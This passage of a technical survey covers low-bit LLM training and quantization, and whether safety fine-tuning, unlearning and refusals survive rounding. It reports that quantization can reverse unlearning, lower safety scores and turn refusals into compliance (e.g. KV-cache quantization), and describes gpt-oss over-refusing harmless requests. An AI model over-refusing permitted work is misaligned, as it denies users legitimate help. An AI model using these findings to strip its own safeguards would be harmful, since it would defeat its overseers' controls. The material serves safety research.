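and the model computes with γŴ. Suppose a matrix contains 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.6. The mean magnitude γ is 0.5, and dividing by it gives 1.8, −0.8, 0.2 and −1.2. After clipping and rounding, these become 1, −1, 0 and −1, so the model uses 0.5, −0.5, 0 and −0.5. Any weight smaller than half of γ becomes zero, which would be about 31% of the weights if they followed a normal distribution. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information.

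Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, describe a version with 2 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens. The model rounds activations to 8 bits, using a separate step size for each token. After pretraining, they fine-tuned it on conversations and then on human preferences about helpfulness and safety.

The comparison models were instruction-tuned 16-bit models of similar size. The memory figures in this table exclude the embeddings. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects.

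| Model | Memory | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 2 GB | 9 trillion | 45.58 | 38.21 | 44.90 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.4 GB | 2 trillion | 39.91 | 31.16 | 43.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.6 GB | 18 trillion | 60.25 | 56.79 | 55.23 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 3.2 GB | 11 trillion | 49.24 | 45.11 | 48.70 |
| MiniCPM 2B | 4.8 GB | 1.1 trillion | 51.82 | 4.40 | 42.05 |
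| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 0.4 GB | 4 trillion | 53.17 | 58.38 | 54.19 |

BitNet scored within about a point of the best model while using less than a sixth of its memory. Its main weakness relative to Qwen2.5 was knowledge. Even 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ copies of Qwen2.5 scored higher on MMLU (58.06 and 57.43), although BitNet beat both on GSM8K and on following instructions. Models converted to ternary weights after training did much worse than BitNet. Across 11 tests, converted models with 7 and 8 billion parameters averaged 50.76 and 49.75, while BitNet averaged 60.68.

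These models differ in training data as well as precision, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of ternary weights. The Spectra suite comes closer because Kaushal and colleagues trained its ternary and 16-bit models on the same 300 billion tokens, at nine sizes from 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They also used GPTQ to quantize the 16-bit models to 3, 4, 6 and 8 bits.

At 3.9 billion parameters, the ternary model matched the 16-bit model on benchmarks of commonsense reasoning and knowledge while taking up 5.9 times less space. But it was worse at predicting web text, with about the same loss as a 16-bit model with 1.1 billion parameters. At the largest sizes, ternary models did better on commonsense and reasoning tests than 4-bit copies with the same number of parameters.

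Kaushal and colleagues fitted the loss of each family to its number of parameters N:

ternary: 185 / N^0.26 + 1.76

16-bit: 159 / N^0.26 + 1.67

They conclude that the difference becomes insignificant in large models, but the formulas imply that it shrinks without ever disappearing. As N grows, the first terms approach zero and the losses approach 1.76 and 1.67, a gap of about 5%. The benchmarks evidently did not detect a real difference between the models, so equal benchmark scores are weak evidence that two models behave alike.

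### Three practices called 4-bit training

People use phrases such as "trained in 4-bit" for three practices: doing training arithmetic in 4 bits to save time, applying QAT to an existing model, and releasing a model in a 4-bit format. These practices have different effects on the weights that users receive.

NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format, is the main example of 4-bit training arithmetic. It represents each number as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, multiplied by a scale that 16 neighboring numbers share. That scale is an 8-bit floating-point number, and another scale, stored in 32 bits, applies to the whole tensor. The older MXFP4 format uses the same eight magnitudes, but 32 numbers share each scale, which must be a power of two.

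Outliers still increase rounding error in these formats. If the eight numbers from the first section share an NVFP4 scale with a 20, the scale has to be about 3.3 so that 6, the format's largest value, can represent 20. The two values of magnitude 1 then round to a magnitude of about 1.7, and the six smaller ones round to zero. The outlier affects only the block of 16 values that share its scale.

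*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The training run rounded the inputs to most large matrix multiplications to NVFP4, in both the forward and backward passes. Four measures kept it stable:

- About 16% of the linear layers, mostly near the end of the network, stayed at 16 bits.
- Hadamard rotations spread out outliers in the calculation of weight gradients.
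- Weights shared scales in blocks of 16 by 16, so that the forward and backward passes used the same rounded weights.
- Gradients were subject to stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random in proportion to distance. A gradient of 0.4 between grid values of 0 and 0.5 becomes 0.5 with a probability of 80%, so the average is still 0.4.

For most of the run, the model's loss was less than 1% higher than that of a model trained in FP8, and at the end it was slightly more than 1.5% higher. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 model.

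The optimizer kept the main weights at 32 bits and NVIDIA ran the reported tests at 16 bits, so this method doesn't produce a 4-bit model. Because the forward pass rounds the weights, as in QAT, the model may well tolerate later conversion to NVFP4 better than an ordinary model would. The benchmarks don't measure that tolerance, for NVFP4 or any other format. NVIDIA also suggests switching to 16-bit arithmetic near the end of training to reduce the loss gap, which would remove the rounding while the weights approach their final values.

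NVIDIA used NVFP4 for all 25 trillion tokens of its Nemotron 3 Super model's pretraining, according to *Stage 0*, its guide to the process. The company's marketing is easy to misread because it promotes this "native NVFP4 pretraining" as an alternative to compressing a finished model. NVIDIA still offers the finished assistant in separate 16-bit, FP8 and NVFP4 versions, and describes the last as "post-trained and NVFP4 quantized". The NVFP4 version is therefore a quantized copy made after the model learned to act as an assistant, and tests of the 16-bit version don't cover it.

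Google applied QAT to its existing Gemma 3 models, fine-tuning each for about 5,000 steps with simulated rounding and using the unquantized model's probabilities as targets (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). If the unquantized model gives a 55% probability to an apologetic opening and 45% to a helpful one, the quantized model is trained to reproduce those probabilities, whereas training on a fixed text would reward only the token that comes next in that text. This could preserve refusals directly, provided the training data include requests that the original model refuses. Google matched the data to those used in pretraining and later training, but the report's description of QAT doesn't mention harmful requests.

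Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger model released in November 2025. The company applied QAT during the later stages of training and released most of the weights as 4-bit integers.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights in MXFP4. OpenAI also used MXFP4 rounding during the later stages of training, so gpt-oss is an example of both QAT and a 4-bit release. The release format alone isn't enough to tell how a developer produced the rounded weights. The 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Super doesn't share gpt-oss's training history, although its name and format might suggest that it does.

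### Outliers during NVFP4 training

Training with 4-bit arithmetic doesn't prevent outliers. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked outliers in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with standard softmax attention and a 1.3-billion-parameter model with gated linear attention, which replaces softmax with a running memory of the text.

Early in training, large activations appeared briefly in one channel and then in another. Later they settled into a small set of "hot channels" and stayed there for the rest of the run. The kurtosis of the weights also rose and then leveled off.

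Dong and colleagues trace the outliers to three components:

- **Softmax attention:** the largest logit grew from about 4 to 10 during training, which fits the earlier explanation that heads need extreme logits to ignore most tokens.
- **The memory gate in linear attention:** the gate needs an input of around −120 to erase its memory and a large positive input to keep it. This gate has a different job from the output gates that reduced outliers in Qiu and colleagues' models.
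- **SwiGLU feed-forward blocks:** the two projections that these blocks multiply became more alike during training, which amplified large values.

Linear attention had lower kurtosis across whole tensors, especially in the weights, but some small blocks still contained sharp spikes. NVFP4 sets its scales by block, so a tensor-wide average can make a model look easier to round than it is.

Because hot channels stay in the same place, the training software can search for them only occasionally and treat them separately. Dong and colleagues calculate what rounding removes from these channels and add it back to the matrix multiplication. They also keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. These changes reduced the loss gap with 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58% in the linear-attention model, which was trained on 60 billion tokens. They mostly make training more accurate but don't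 remove the outliers, so anyone who later quantizes the finished model still has to deal with them.

### One model at several widths

QAT normally prepares a model for one bit width, while multi-precision training produces one set of weights that works at several. Nair, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Matryoshka Quantization*, use the fact that an 8-bit integer already contains shorter ones. The number 234 is 11101010 in binary. Its first four bits, 1110, are a 4-bit number, and its first two, 11, are a 2-bit number. To extract an r-bit model, they calculate

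S(q, r) = clip(round(q / 2^(8−r)), 0, 2^r − 1) · 2^(8−r)

for each 8-bit integer q. The multiplication at the end returns the result to the 8-bit scale, so every width can share the same quantization step. At 4 bits, 234 / 16 is about 14.6, which rounds to 15 and becomes 240. At 2 bits, 234 / 64 is about 3.7, which rounds to 4. Two bits can only represent 0 to 3, so the formula clips the 4 to 3 and returns 192.

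Training minimizes a weighted sum of the losses at three widths:

L = λ₈L₈ + λ₄L₄ + λ₂L₂

Each L_r is the model's loss when it uses r bits per weight, and the coefficients λ set how much each bit width counts. All three losses are used to update the same latent weights.

The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests for Gemma-2 9B, which scored 74.38% at 16 bits. Nair and colleagues quantized only the feed-forward blocks. "Sliced" means taking the leading bits of a model trained only for 8 bits.

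| Bits | QAT for that width | Sliced 8-bit model | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74.17% | 74.17% | 74.52% |
| 6 | 74.31% | 74.15% | 74.30% |
| 4 | 73.26% | 73.36% | 73.24% |
| 3 | 69.90% | 68.70% | 70.41% |
| 2 | 56.02% | 40.40% | 62.29% |

The Matryoshka model also worked at 3 and 6 bits, although its training didn't include those widths. At 2 bits, the Matryoshka model beat the model trained specifically for that width, but the choice of method made little difference at 4 bits and above. The 2-bit gain didn't come from training several widths together, because keeping the 8-bit integers but minimizing only the 2-bit loss gave 62.66%. Nair and colleagues suggest that the six extra bits give the optimizer more freedom to find good 2-bit values.

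Quantizing the attention weights as well made results much worse. The Matryoshka model kept 74.01% at 4 bits but fell to 63.63% at 3 bits and 44.19% at 2 bits.

The first draft by Nair and colleagues overstated the 2-bit results. It reported gains of up to 10% over standard methods, but its formula lacked the clipping step, so the 4 in the example above stayed a 4, which needs a third bit to store. The published version reports gains of up to 7% with QAT and 4% with OmniQuant, a method that adjusts scales and offsets instead of the weights.

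The old figures still appear in later work. *Bit-by-Bit* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares its 2-bit version of Mistral-7B, which scores 65.37%, with a Matryoshka score of 65.99%, but the corrected Matryoshka score is 62.75%.

Xu and colleagues introduce the bit widths gradually, training first at 8 bits, then at 8 and 4, and finally at 8, 4 and 2. Each stage gives the next a better starting point. In a related experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, lowering the precision in stages gave a 2-bit perplexity of 24.60, compared with 31.88 for training at 2 bits from the start. Splitting the worst outlier channels in two reduced perplexity further, to 17.07.

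Sharing weights can still reduce accuracy at every bit width. *WinQ* trained one copy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits together, adding random noise to the weights to stabilize training. The shared model's perplexity was 11.6 at 4 bits and 20.7 at 1 bit, compared with 10.3 and 16.9 for models trained for a single width. Matryoshka training gave 12.6 and 44.0.

In *MatGPTQ*, Kleinegger, Crnčević and Alistarh (2026) get similar flexibility without retraining. They adapt GPTQ to choose one grid for all the target widths and to compensate for a weighted average of the errors at those widths. They also replace the rounding in the slicing formula by keeping only the leading bits and shifting the result to the middle of the range it represents. They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, quantizing both its attention and feed-forward weights. Before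 quantization, the model averaged 76.96 on tests of reasoning, math, knowledge and following instructions.

| Bits | Separate GPTQ models | Sliced 8-bit GPTQ model | Matryoshka | MatGPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.62 | 76.62 | 76.26 | 76.37 |
| 6 | 76.28 | 76.48 | 75.70 | 76.30 |
| 4 | 75.09 | 74.10 | 73.46 | 75.37 |
| 3 | 69.02 | 51.16 | 49.65 | 68.83 |

The Matryoshka column comes from Kleinegger and colleagues' reimplementation with OmniQuant, because the original code isn't public. MatGPTQ was about as good as making a separate model for each bit width, but it still lost accuracy at 3 bits, scoring 68.28 on math problems compared with 85.75 for the original model.

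Other nested designs replace the integers, as in *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026), where each group of weights is a sum of entries from several lookup tables. Training ensures that the model still works when it uses only the first few tables, so leaving out the rest gives a smaller model.

### Testing the shipped weights or their source

When someone else quantizes a 16-bit chat model, the developer has tested the original weights but not the quantized ones that people run. If the release is already low-bit, as with BitNet or gpt-oss, the developer can run refusal tests on the same weights that users download, without having to predict how rounding will affect refusal. Releasing a low-bit model doesn't itself make it safer, but a developer who finds a problem can fix it before release.

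That advantage lasts only while users keep the same weight values. Unpacking a 4-bit file to 16 bits doesn't change them, but converting it to another 4-bit format often does. Suppose the largest value in an MXFP4 block is 6. A signed 4-bit integer grid for that block has a step of 6/7, or about 0.86. The values 0.5 and 1 both become 0.86, and 1.5 and 2 both become 1.71. The new file has about the same size and the same nominal precision, but the developer never tested the model it contains.

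Ternary weights are easier to convert, but whether the conversion is exact depends on the grid. A signed 4-bit grid represents −γ, 0 and γ exactly, as −7, 0 and 7. A grid with a zero point has 16 levels from −γ to γ, so none falls exactly in the middle. If the grid is shifted to represent zero exactly, as in the standard formula, −γ and γ are each off by about 7%.

A worse mistake is to quantize the 16-bit master weights of a model trained to run with ternary weights. Ma and colleagues released BitNet as packed ternary weights, as a GGUF file and as 16-bit master weights, which they label for training only. In the earlier example, the master weights were 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.6, but the model always computed with 0.5, −0.5, 0 and −0.5. Rounding the master weights to 4 bits gives about 0.9, −0.39, 0.13 and −0.64, which closely match the master weights but not the values the model used. Conversely,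 if developers fine-tune the master weights, exporting them to ternary form can erase the fine-tuning.

When a developer releases a QAT model alongside an ordinary version, anyone can still quantize the ordinary one. Google can test its quantized Gemma files, for example, but safety results for those official 4-bit files don't apply to copies that others make from the 16-bit release.

The same weights can run with different arithmetic on different chips. NVIDIA designed the NVFP4 file of Nemotron 3 Ultra to run on two generations of its chips. The older Hopper chips keep activations at 16 bits (W4A16), while the newer Blackwell chips round them to 4 bits (W4A4). A refusal test on one generation therefore doesn't fully cover the other.

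With multi-precision models, a developer can test every width it supports, and users who need a smaller model can slice one from the official file instead of making their own. Testing five widths takes about five times as much work as testing one, which is manageable. But Nair and colleagues also let each layer use a different width, and a model with 40 layers and three choices for each has 3^40 versions (about 12 quintillion), too many to test. Kleinegger and colleagues' software can also change the width during a reply, so the first words, on which refusal largely depends, could come from a different version than the rest.

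## Whether small safety updates survive rounding

Safety training starts from a model that can already write fluently, so it changes each weight only slightly. Adam moves a weight by roughly its learning rate at each step, so 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.000001 move it by about 0.001 at most. If the largest weight in a group is 0.14, neighboring values on a signed 4-bit grid are 0.02 apart. Whether rounding erases an update 20 times smaller than this spacing depends on where the weights were before the update.

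### What rounding does to a small update

Suppose training adds d to a weight, and quantization then rounds the weight to a grid with step s, where d is smaller than s. The numbers that round to the same grid value form a cell of width s. The rounded weight changes only if the update moves the weight into the next cell, which happens only if it started within d of the boundary. If weights are spread uniformly within their cells, a fraction d/s of them change cells.

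Each weight that crosses changes by a full step, s. For the change in the rounded weight, this gives:

average = (d/s) · s = d

variance = (d/s) · s² − d² = d(s − d)

If training adds d = 0.001 to each weight and the rounding step is s = 0.02, 5% of the rounded weights change by 0.02 and the other 95% don't change. The average change is 0.001, equal to the update, but the standard deviation is 0.0044, more than four times the update.

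A layer adds up contributions from many weights, so some of the rounding noise cancels. If n weights have the same update and the same input, the total update grows with n, while independent noise grows only with √n. The noise is as large as the update for 19 weights and about 7% of it for 4,096. A small change spread over many weights can therefore survive rounding, while the same change to only a handful of weights may not.

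If the model was already quantized before the safety update, every weight starts on a grid value, s/2 from the nearest rounding boundary. Rounding to the same grid then undoes any update smaller than s/2. In the example, 0% of the weights change instead of 5%, and averaging over more weights recovers none of the update.

This table compares both cases for the same update of 0.001.

| Step | Uniform start: weights that change | Uniform start: average change | Uniform start: standard deviation | Start on the grid: change in every weight |
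|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (4-bit) | 5% | 0.001 | 0.0044 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0 |
| 0.0011 (8-bit) | 91% | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |

Smaller rounding steps help in both cases, so training choices that shrink the step should help a safety update survive. Starting from already quantized weights can make it less likely to survive. Experiments are needed to measure how much a given amount of noise changes a model's behavior, because the formulas don't predict it. Most of the relevant experiments measured a preference, memorized text, writing style or math, so they test the mechanism but not refusal. The one experiment that counted refusals tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on harmless requests.

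### Updates to 16-bit models

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, measured both how much of an update survived rounding and how the model then behaved. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences written by a copy of the model instructed to prefer pandas. The sequences never mention pandas, yet the fine-tuned models gave "panda" as their favorite animal with a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for control models. Researchers call this transfer of a preference through unrelated data subliminal learning.

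Masud and Shefa then quantized the models to 4 bits with two methods that need no sample text. NF4 uses 16 unevenly spaced values suited to normally distributed weights, and HQQ fits its grid to the weights. HQQ preserved 99.8% of the update along its original direction, and NF4 99.4%. This matches the derivation, in which the noise averages out over billions of weights.

The behavior was much less stable. The panda probability rose to between 61% and 67% with HQQ and fell to between 28% and 30% with NF4, even though the two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. The controls stayed near 17%. Shuffling HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights, without changing their sizes, changed the gap between fine-tuned models and controls to between 0.22 and 1.58 times its 16-bit value. At 8 bits, the gap was between 1.03 and 1.10 times its 16-bit value.

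A preference taught through text that openly mentions pandas was steadier, staying between 0.98 and 1.19 times its 16-bit strength across the quantized versions. Safety training also demonstrates the intended behavior openly, so refusal may resemble this case more closely. But the models trained on open text needed only 9 training steps to match the strength that the others reached in 342, and their weight updates also differed in size. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of open training from that of update size.

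Unlearning, which fine-tunes a model to forget particular text such as private or copyrighted material, is a closer analogy to safety training because it suppresses something the model can already do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that 4-bit rounding largely reverses unlearning. With methods that also protect the model's other abilities, unlearned models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

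The table gives scores on questions about news articles that the models were supposed to forget. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on those articles, and negative preference optimization treats them as rejected answers. The versions of both methods used here also trained the model on text it was supposed to remember.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
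| Gradient ascent | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Negative preference optimization | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| Trained without the articles | 33.1 | not given | 36.0 |

At 4 bits, the unlearned models retained almost as much knowledge of the articles as the model quantized without unlearning. A model never trained on the articles barely improved after rounding (last row), so rounding itself did not supply the answers. GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results as plain rounding.

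Zhang and colleagues explain that unlearning changes weights so little that the models before and after it round to nearly the same values. They add that a weight's change must exceed the quantization step to have any effect. That condition is too strict, because these models' weights did not start on a 4-bit grid, and a weight near a rounding boundary can cross it after a tiny change. The derivation still supports a weaker version of their account, in which small updates change few of the rounded weights. Unlearning often uses very low learning rates, and if d is 0.0001 instead of 0.001, only 0.5% of weights round to a different value and the noise in each weight is 14 times as large as the update.

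Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, attribute the reversal to curvature. They found that the loss for forgetting changed much more sharply around the unlearned weights than the loss for retained text. The same rounding noise can therefore undo the forgetting while barely affecting other abilities. These explanations are compatible, since rounding noise is larger relative to a small update and sharp curvature makes that noise more harmful.

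Wang, Deng and colleagues tried to flatten the loss by simulating rounding in the most sensitive rows of weights during unlearning and updating only the layers that mattered most for forgetting. With gradient ascent, this lowered the 4-bit score on the forgotten articles from 50.1 to 28.3, about the same as at full precision. The score on retained articles also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8, close to its full-precision value of 34.2.

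Larger updates also helped, but they sometimes sharply lowered scores on other tests. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the modules most relevant to the forgotten text. With negative preference optimization, the 4-bit model's score for reproducing Harry Potter passages fell from 66.0 to 0. With gradient ascent, the same approach lowered the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

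In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) made larger updates by training small matrices, called adapters, while the model's original weights stayed frozen. They added the matrices' product to those weights before rounding the model to 4 bits. With negative preference optimization, this raised the quantized model's score on retained book material from 50.17 to 58.10. The adapters also allowed learning rates of 0.0001 or more, so the benefit may come from the larger updates, from confining them to a few directions, or from both.

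Safety benchmark scores also partly revert toward those of the pretrained model, though the cause is less clear. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used SafetyBench, which measures how accurately models answer safety questions. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.3 and its fine-tuned chat version 62.6. Rounding the chat version to W4A4 with QuaRot lowered its score to 54.8, a loss of nearly two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning. Its average on 11 general tasks also fell by 5 points, so the safety loss may partly reflect damage to the model's general abilities.

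Wee and colleagues raised the SafetyBench score to 60.1 by changing what the quantization method optimizes. Their loss rewards the quantized model for matching the chat model's predictions and for differing from the pretrained model's predictions where those two models disagree most. The method needs only ordinary calibration text. SafetyBench tests whether a model recognizes safe answers, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the model refuses more harmful requests.

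### Updates to models already on a grid

In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning that starts from quantized weights. They trained an adapter for an NVFP4 version of Llama-3.1-8B, merged it into the weights and rounded the result back to NVFP4. The adapter had raised accuracy from 49.2% to 93.0% on a test of sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, but accuracy fell to 55.6% after merging and plain rounding.

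A quantizer that minimizes error tends to undo a small update, because the original weights are already on the grid and extremely close to the updated ones. In gpt-oss-120B, an MXFP4 model, Li and colleagues found that the median update was 45 to 200 times smaller than the distance to the nearest rounding boundary. When they chose each block's scale to minimize squared error, accuracy on a news-sorting task fell by 16.8 points to 75.6%, close to the original model's 74.0%.

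Plain rounding lowered gpt-oss-120B's accuracy on the same task by only 2.6 points because the update changed the rounding grid in some blocks. MXFP4 scales must be powers of two, and a tiny increase in a block's largest weight can make the rounding rule choose the next scale up. This happened in 30.2% of blocks. Updating only those blocks gave 89.6% accuracy, compared with 92.6% before merging. Updating only the others gave 74.7%, about the same as the original model's 74.6%, so the update was lost where the grid stayed the same, as the derivation predicts.

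GPTQ also preserved most of the updates, keeping 94% of the adapter's gain on the banking test, compared with 15% for plain rounding. Its error compensation lets many small losses add up until one weight moves by a full step. This makes its failure to preserve unlearning more surprising. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their calibration text was too general to preserve the unlearning.

A model can learn a lot without any of its weights leaving their rounding cells. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) took published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma and trained them on new facts while keeping each weight within its cell. The models learned 83% to 99% of the facts. Rounding the weights with the original scales then restored the released values and erased everything the models had learned. If facts can fit within these cells, a safety update might too. The same rounding would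 then erase the update, and a developer who tested the model only before rounding would not see the loss.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose in *DAQ* (Delta-Aware Quantization) that the quantization scale be chosen to preserve the fine-tuning update. In their example, fine-tuning raises a weight from 5.0 to 5.3, and rounding to the nearest integer returns it to 5. The example uses a starting weight that is already on the rounding grid. The same increase would take a weight of 5.3 to 5.6, which rounds to 6.

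The usual objective takes no account of the original model. Let ΔW be the update, W_post − W_base, and let ΔW_Q be what remains of it after rounding, Q(W_post) − W_base. Then

‖ΔW_Q − ΔW‖² = ‖Q(W_post) − W_post‖²

because W_base cancels. Minimizing this error therefore can't distinguish an error that reverses the update from an equally large one that exaggerates it. Yu and colleagues instead try several scales for each weight matrix and keep the one that best preserves the signs of the individual changes, or the overall direction of ΔW. This requires both sets of weights but no sample text.

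The method was tested on DeepSeek-V3 after fine-tuning it to answer in a distinctive conversational style. The table gives scores out of 2 for versions rounded to FP8 in blocks. Each search was run over three ranges, and the table shows the lowest style score for the squared-error search and the highest for the sign search.

| Version | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 1.501 |
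| Fine-tuned, 16-bit | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| FP8, standard scale | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| FP8, scale chosen for least squared error | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| FP8, scale chosen to preserve signs | 1.718 | 1.380 |

Reducing the ordinary rounding error removed almost all of the new style but left general ability largely intact. Eight-bit rounding did little harm in the experiments on 16-bit models, so the loss at FP8 needs a further explanation. DeepSeek released V3 in FP8, and Yu and colleagues converted it to 16 bits before fine-tuning, so its weights probably started on or near the same grid they were later rounded to. FP8 also has coarser steps than 8-bit integers for large values. A developer with both the original and safety-trained weights could use the same method to protect refusals, but the experiment measured only style and general ability.

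### Ternary codes lost in a 16-bit cast

Even rounding to a 16-bit format can erase small updates if the weights start at values the format can represent exactly. A ternary weight's stored value, or code, switches between zero and nonzero when its latent weight crosses a threshold equal to half the average magnitude. Several labs' documented procedures convert the latent weights to bf16, a 16-bit format, before producing the final codes. Near the threshold, neighboring bf16 values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart.

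The labs also release their latent weights in bf16, so fine-tuning starts from bf16 values. If training moves a latent weight from 0.3 gaps below the threshold to 0.1 gaps above it, the weight's code changes from zero to nonzero. But the weight has moved only 0.4 gaps, less than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values, so converting it to bf16 returns it to its starting value and the code goes back to zero.

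Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) measured this in *Lost in the BF16 Cast* after fine-tuning three ternary models on GSM8K math problems. The table gives results for two of them. Accuracy is strict, so it counts only answers in the format the model learned.

| Model | Learning rate | Accuracy before export | Accuracy after export | Code changes undone by bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-E-1B | 0.000003125 | 58.79% | 0.78% | 96.3% of added codes |
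| Falcon-E-1B | 0.0005 | 15.82% | 16.21% | 0.6% of added codes |
| BitCPM-0.5B | 0.000003125 | 36.13% | 0.39% | 95.3% |
| BitCPM-0.5B | 0.0001 | 26.37% | 26.56% | 4.0% |

The higher learning rates in the table avoided the loss from exporting, but those models were less accurate before exporting. For Falcon-E, a much smaller increase was enough to avoid the loss. At 0.00000625, double the lowest rate, exporting raised accuracy by 6.25 points. Training four times as long at the lowest rate also left no detectable loss. Sahai and colleagues chose the lowest rate to study the effect, whereas Falcon-E's documented rate is 0.0005, so the collapse is a risk of particular training recipes rather than a typical result.

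Falcon-E mostly lost the answer format. The share of replies in the learned format fell from 97.1% to 21.7%. When Sahai and colleagues counted the last number in each reply as the answer, accuracy fell only from 58.79% to 47.07%, still 23 points above the model before fine-tuning. In the third model, BitNet b1.58 2B4T, strict accuracy fell by 27.54 points while last-number accuracy rose by 7.62 points. Refusal is also partly a learned way of beginning a reply, so it might be similarly easy to lose while a model's knowledge stays intact, but this experiment did not test that.

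Small updates can be lost even before the weights are quantized if the latent weights are kept in bf16 throughout training, because bf16 can round small steps away. When Sahai and colleagues trained BitNet this way, none of its ternary codes changed. Its strict accuracy still rose by 55.86 points, so training must have changed the scales or the parameters kept at higher precision. Fine-tuning can therefore affect a model even when its codes stay the same.

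Sahai and colleagues avoided the problem in two ways. They either exported the codes that the model had used in training or adjusted the latent weights slightly so that the labs' tools would produce those codes. In all three models, both methods met the researchers' criterion of losing no more than 4 percentage points in strict accuracy.

### False refusals in gpt-oss

NVIDIA engineers compared post-training quantization (PTQ) with quantization-aware training (QAT) on a task that involves refusal. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on FalseReject, an Amazon dataset for reducing refusals of harmless requests, and separately on non-English reasoning. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) gives the pass rates.

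| Version | FalseReject | Multilingual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original, MXFP4 | 30% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned, 16-bit | 98% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned, then PTQ to MXFP4 | 59% | 89% |
| Fine-tuned, then QAT to MXFP4 | 97% | 100% |

PTQ kept 88% of the improvement in multilingual reasoning but only 43% of the reduction in false refusals. Because gpt-oss starts on the MXFP4 grid, the derivation predicts some reversion toward the original model, but it doesn't explain why refusal behavior reverted more than reasoning did. One possible reason is that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply.

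QAT preserved nearly all of both improvements. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* describes converting the model to 16 bits, fine-tuning it normally, and then fine-tuning it again at a low learning rate with simulated MXFP4 rounding. Going straight to QAT gave lower accuracy. The QAT version received more training than the PTQ version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulated rounding. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their adapters, which lost at most 0.2 points when training included the rounding.

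In this experiment, fine-tuning had taught an overcautious model to refuse less, and rounding made it refuse more often again. If fine-tuning had instead taught a permissive model to refuse harmful requests, the same kind of reversion would make it less safe. The experiment shows that rounding can undo a trained change in refusal behavior, but NVIDIA reported no results on harmful requests, so we don't know how often rounding removes refusals that people want to keep.

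## Whether removing outliers protects refusal

Preventing outliers mainly helps the ordinary values that would otherwise share a quantization step size with outliers. It should therefore protect refusal most when a model's refusals depend on those ordinary values. The nearest test is rotation, which spreads outliers over many channels in a finished model just before rounding. Its effect on refusal has ranged from complete recovery to further loss.

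### An example with two channels

Suppose a model refuses when channel A is positive. A is 0.6 for harmful requests and −0.6 for harmless ones, while channel B varies between −20 and 20 for unrelated reasons. If signed 4-bit quantization uses one step size for both channels, that step is 20/7, or about 2.9. Both values of A then round to zero, so A no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Giving A its own step size would preserve both values. Training that kept B between −1 and 1 would also preserve them, because the shared step would shrink to about 0.14.

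Suppose refusal depends on B instead, which is 20 for harmful requests and −20 for harmless ones. The shared step already fits B, so rounding leaves both values unchanged. Separate steps would make A more accurate but would not improve refusal.

### Lost refusals in a quantized cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) looked for both patterns in real models. The KV cache stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. It grows with the length of the conversation, so companies that serve models often quantize it. Xu and colleagues quantized the cache in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and left the weights at 16 bits.

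The main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. A classifier labeled the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200. On the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits, but about 92% at 2 bits.

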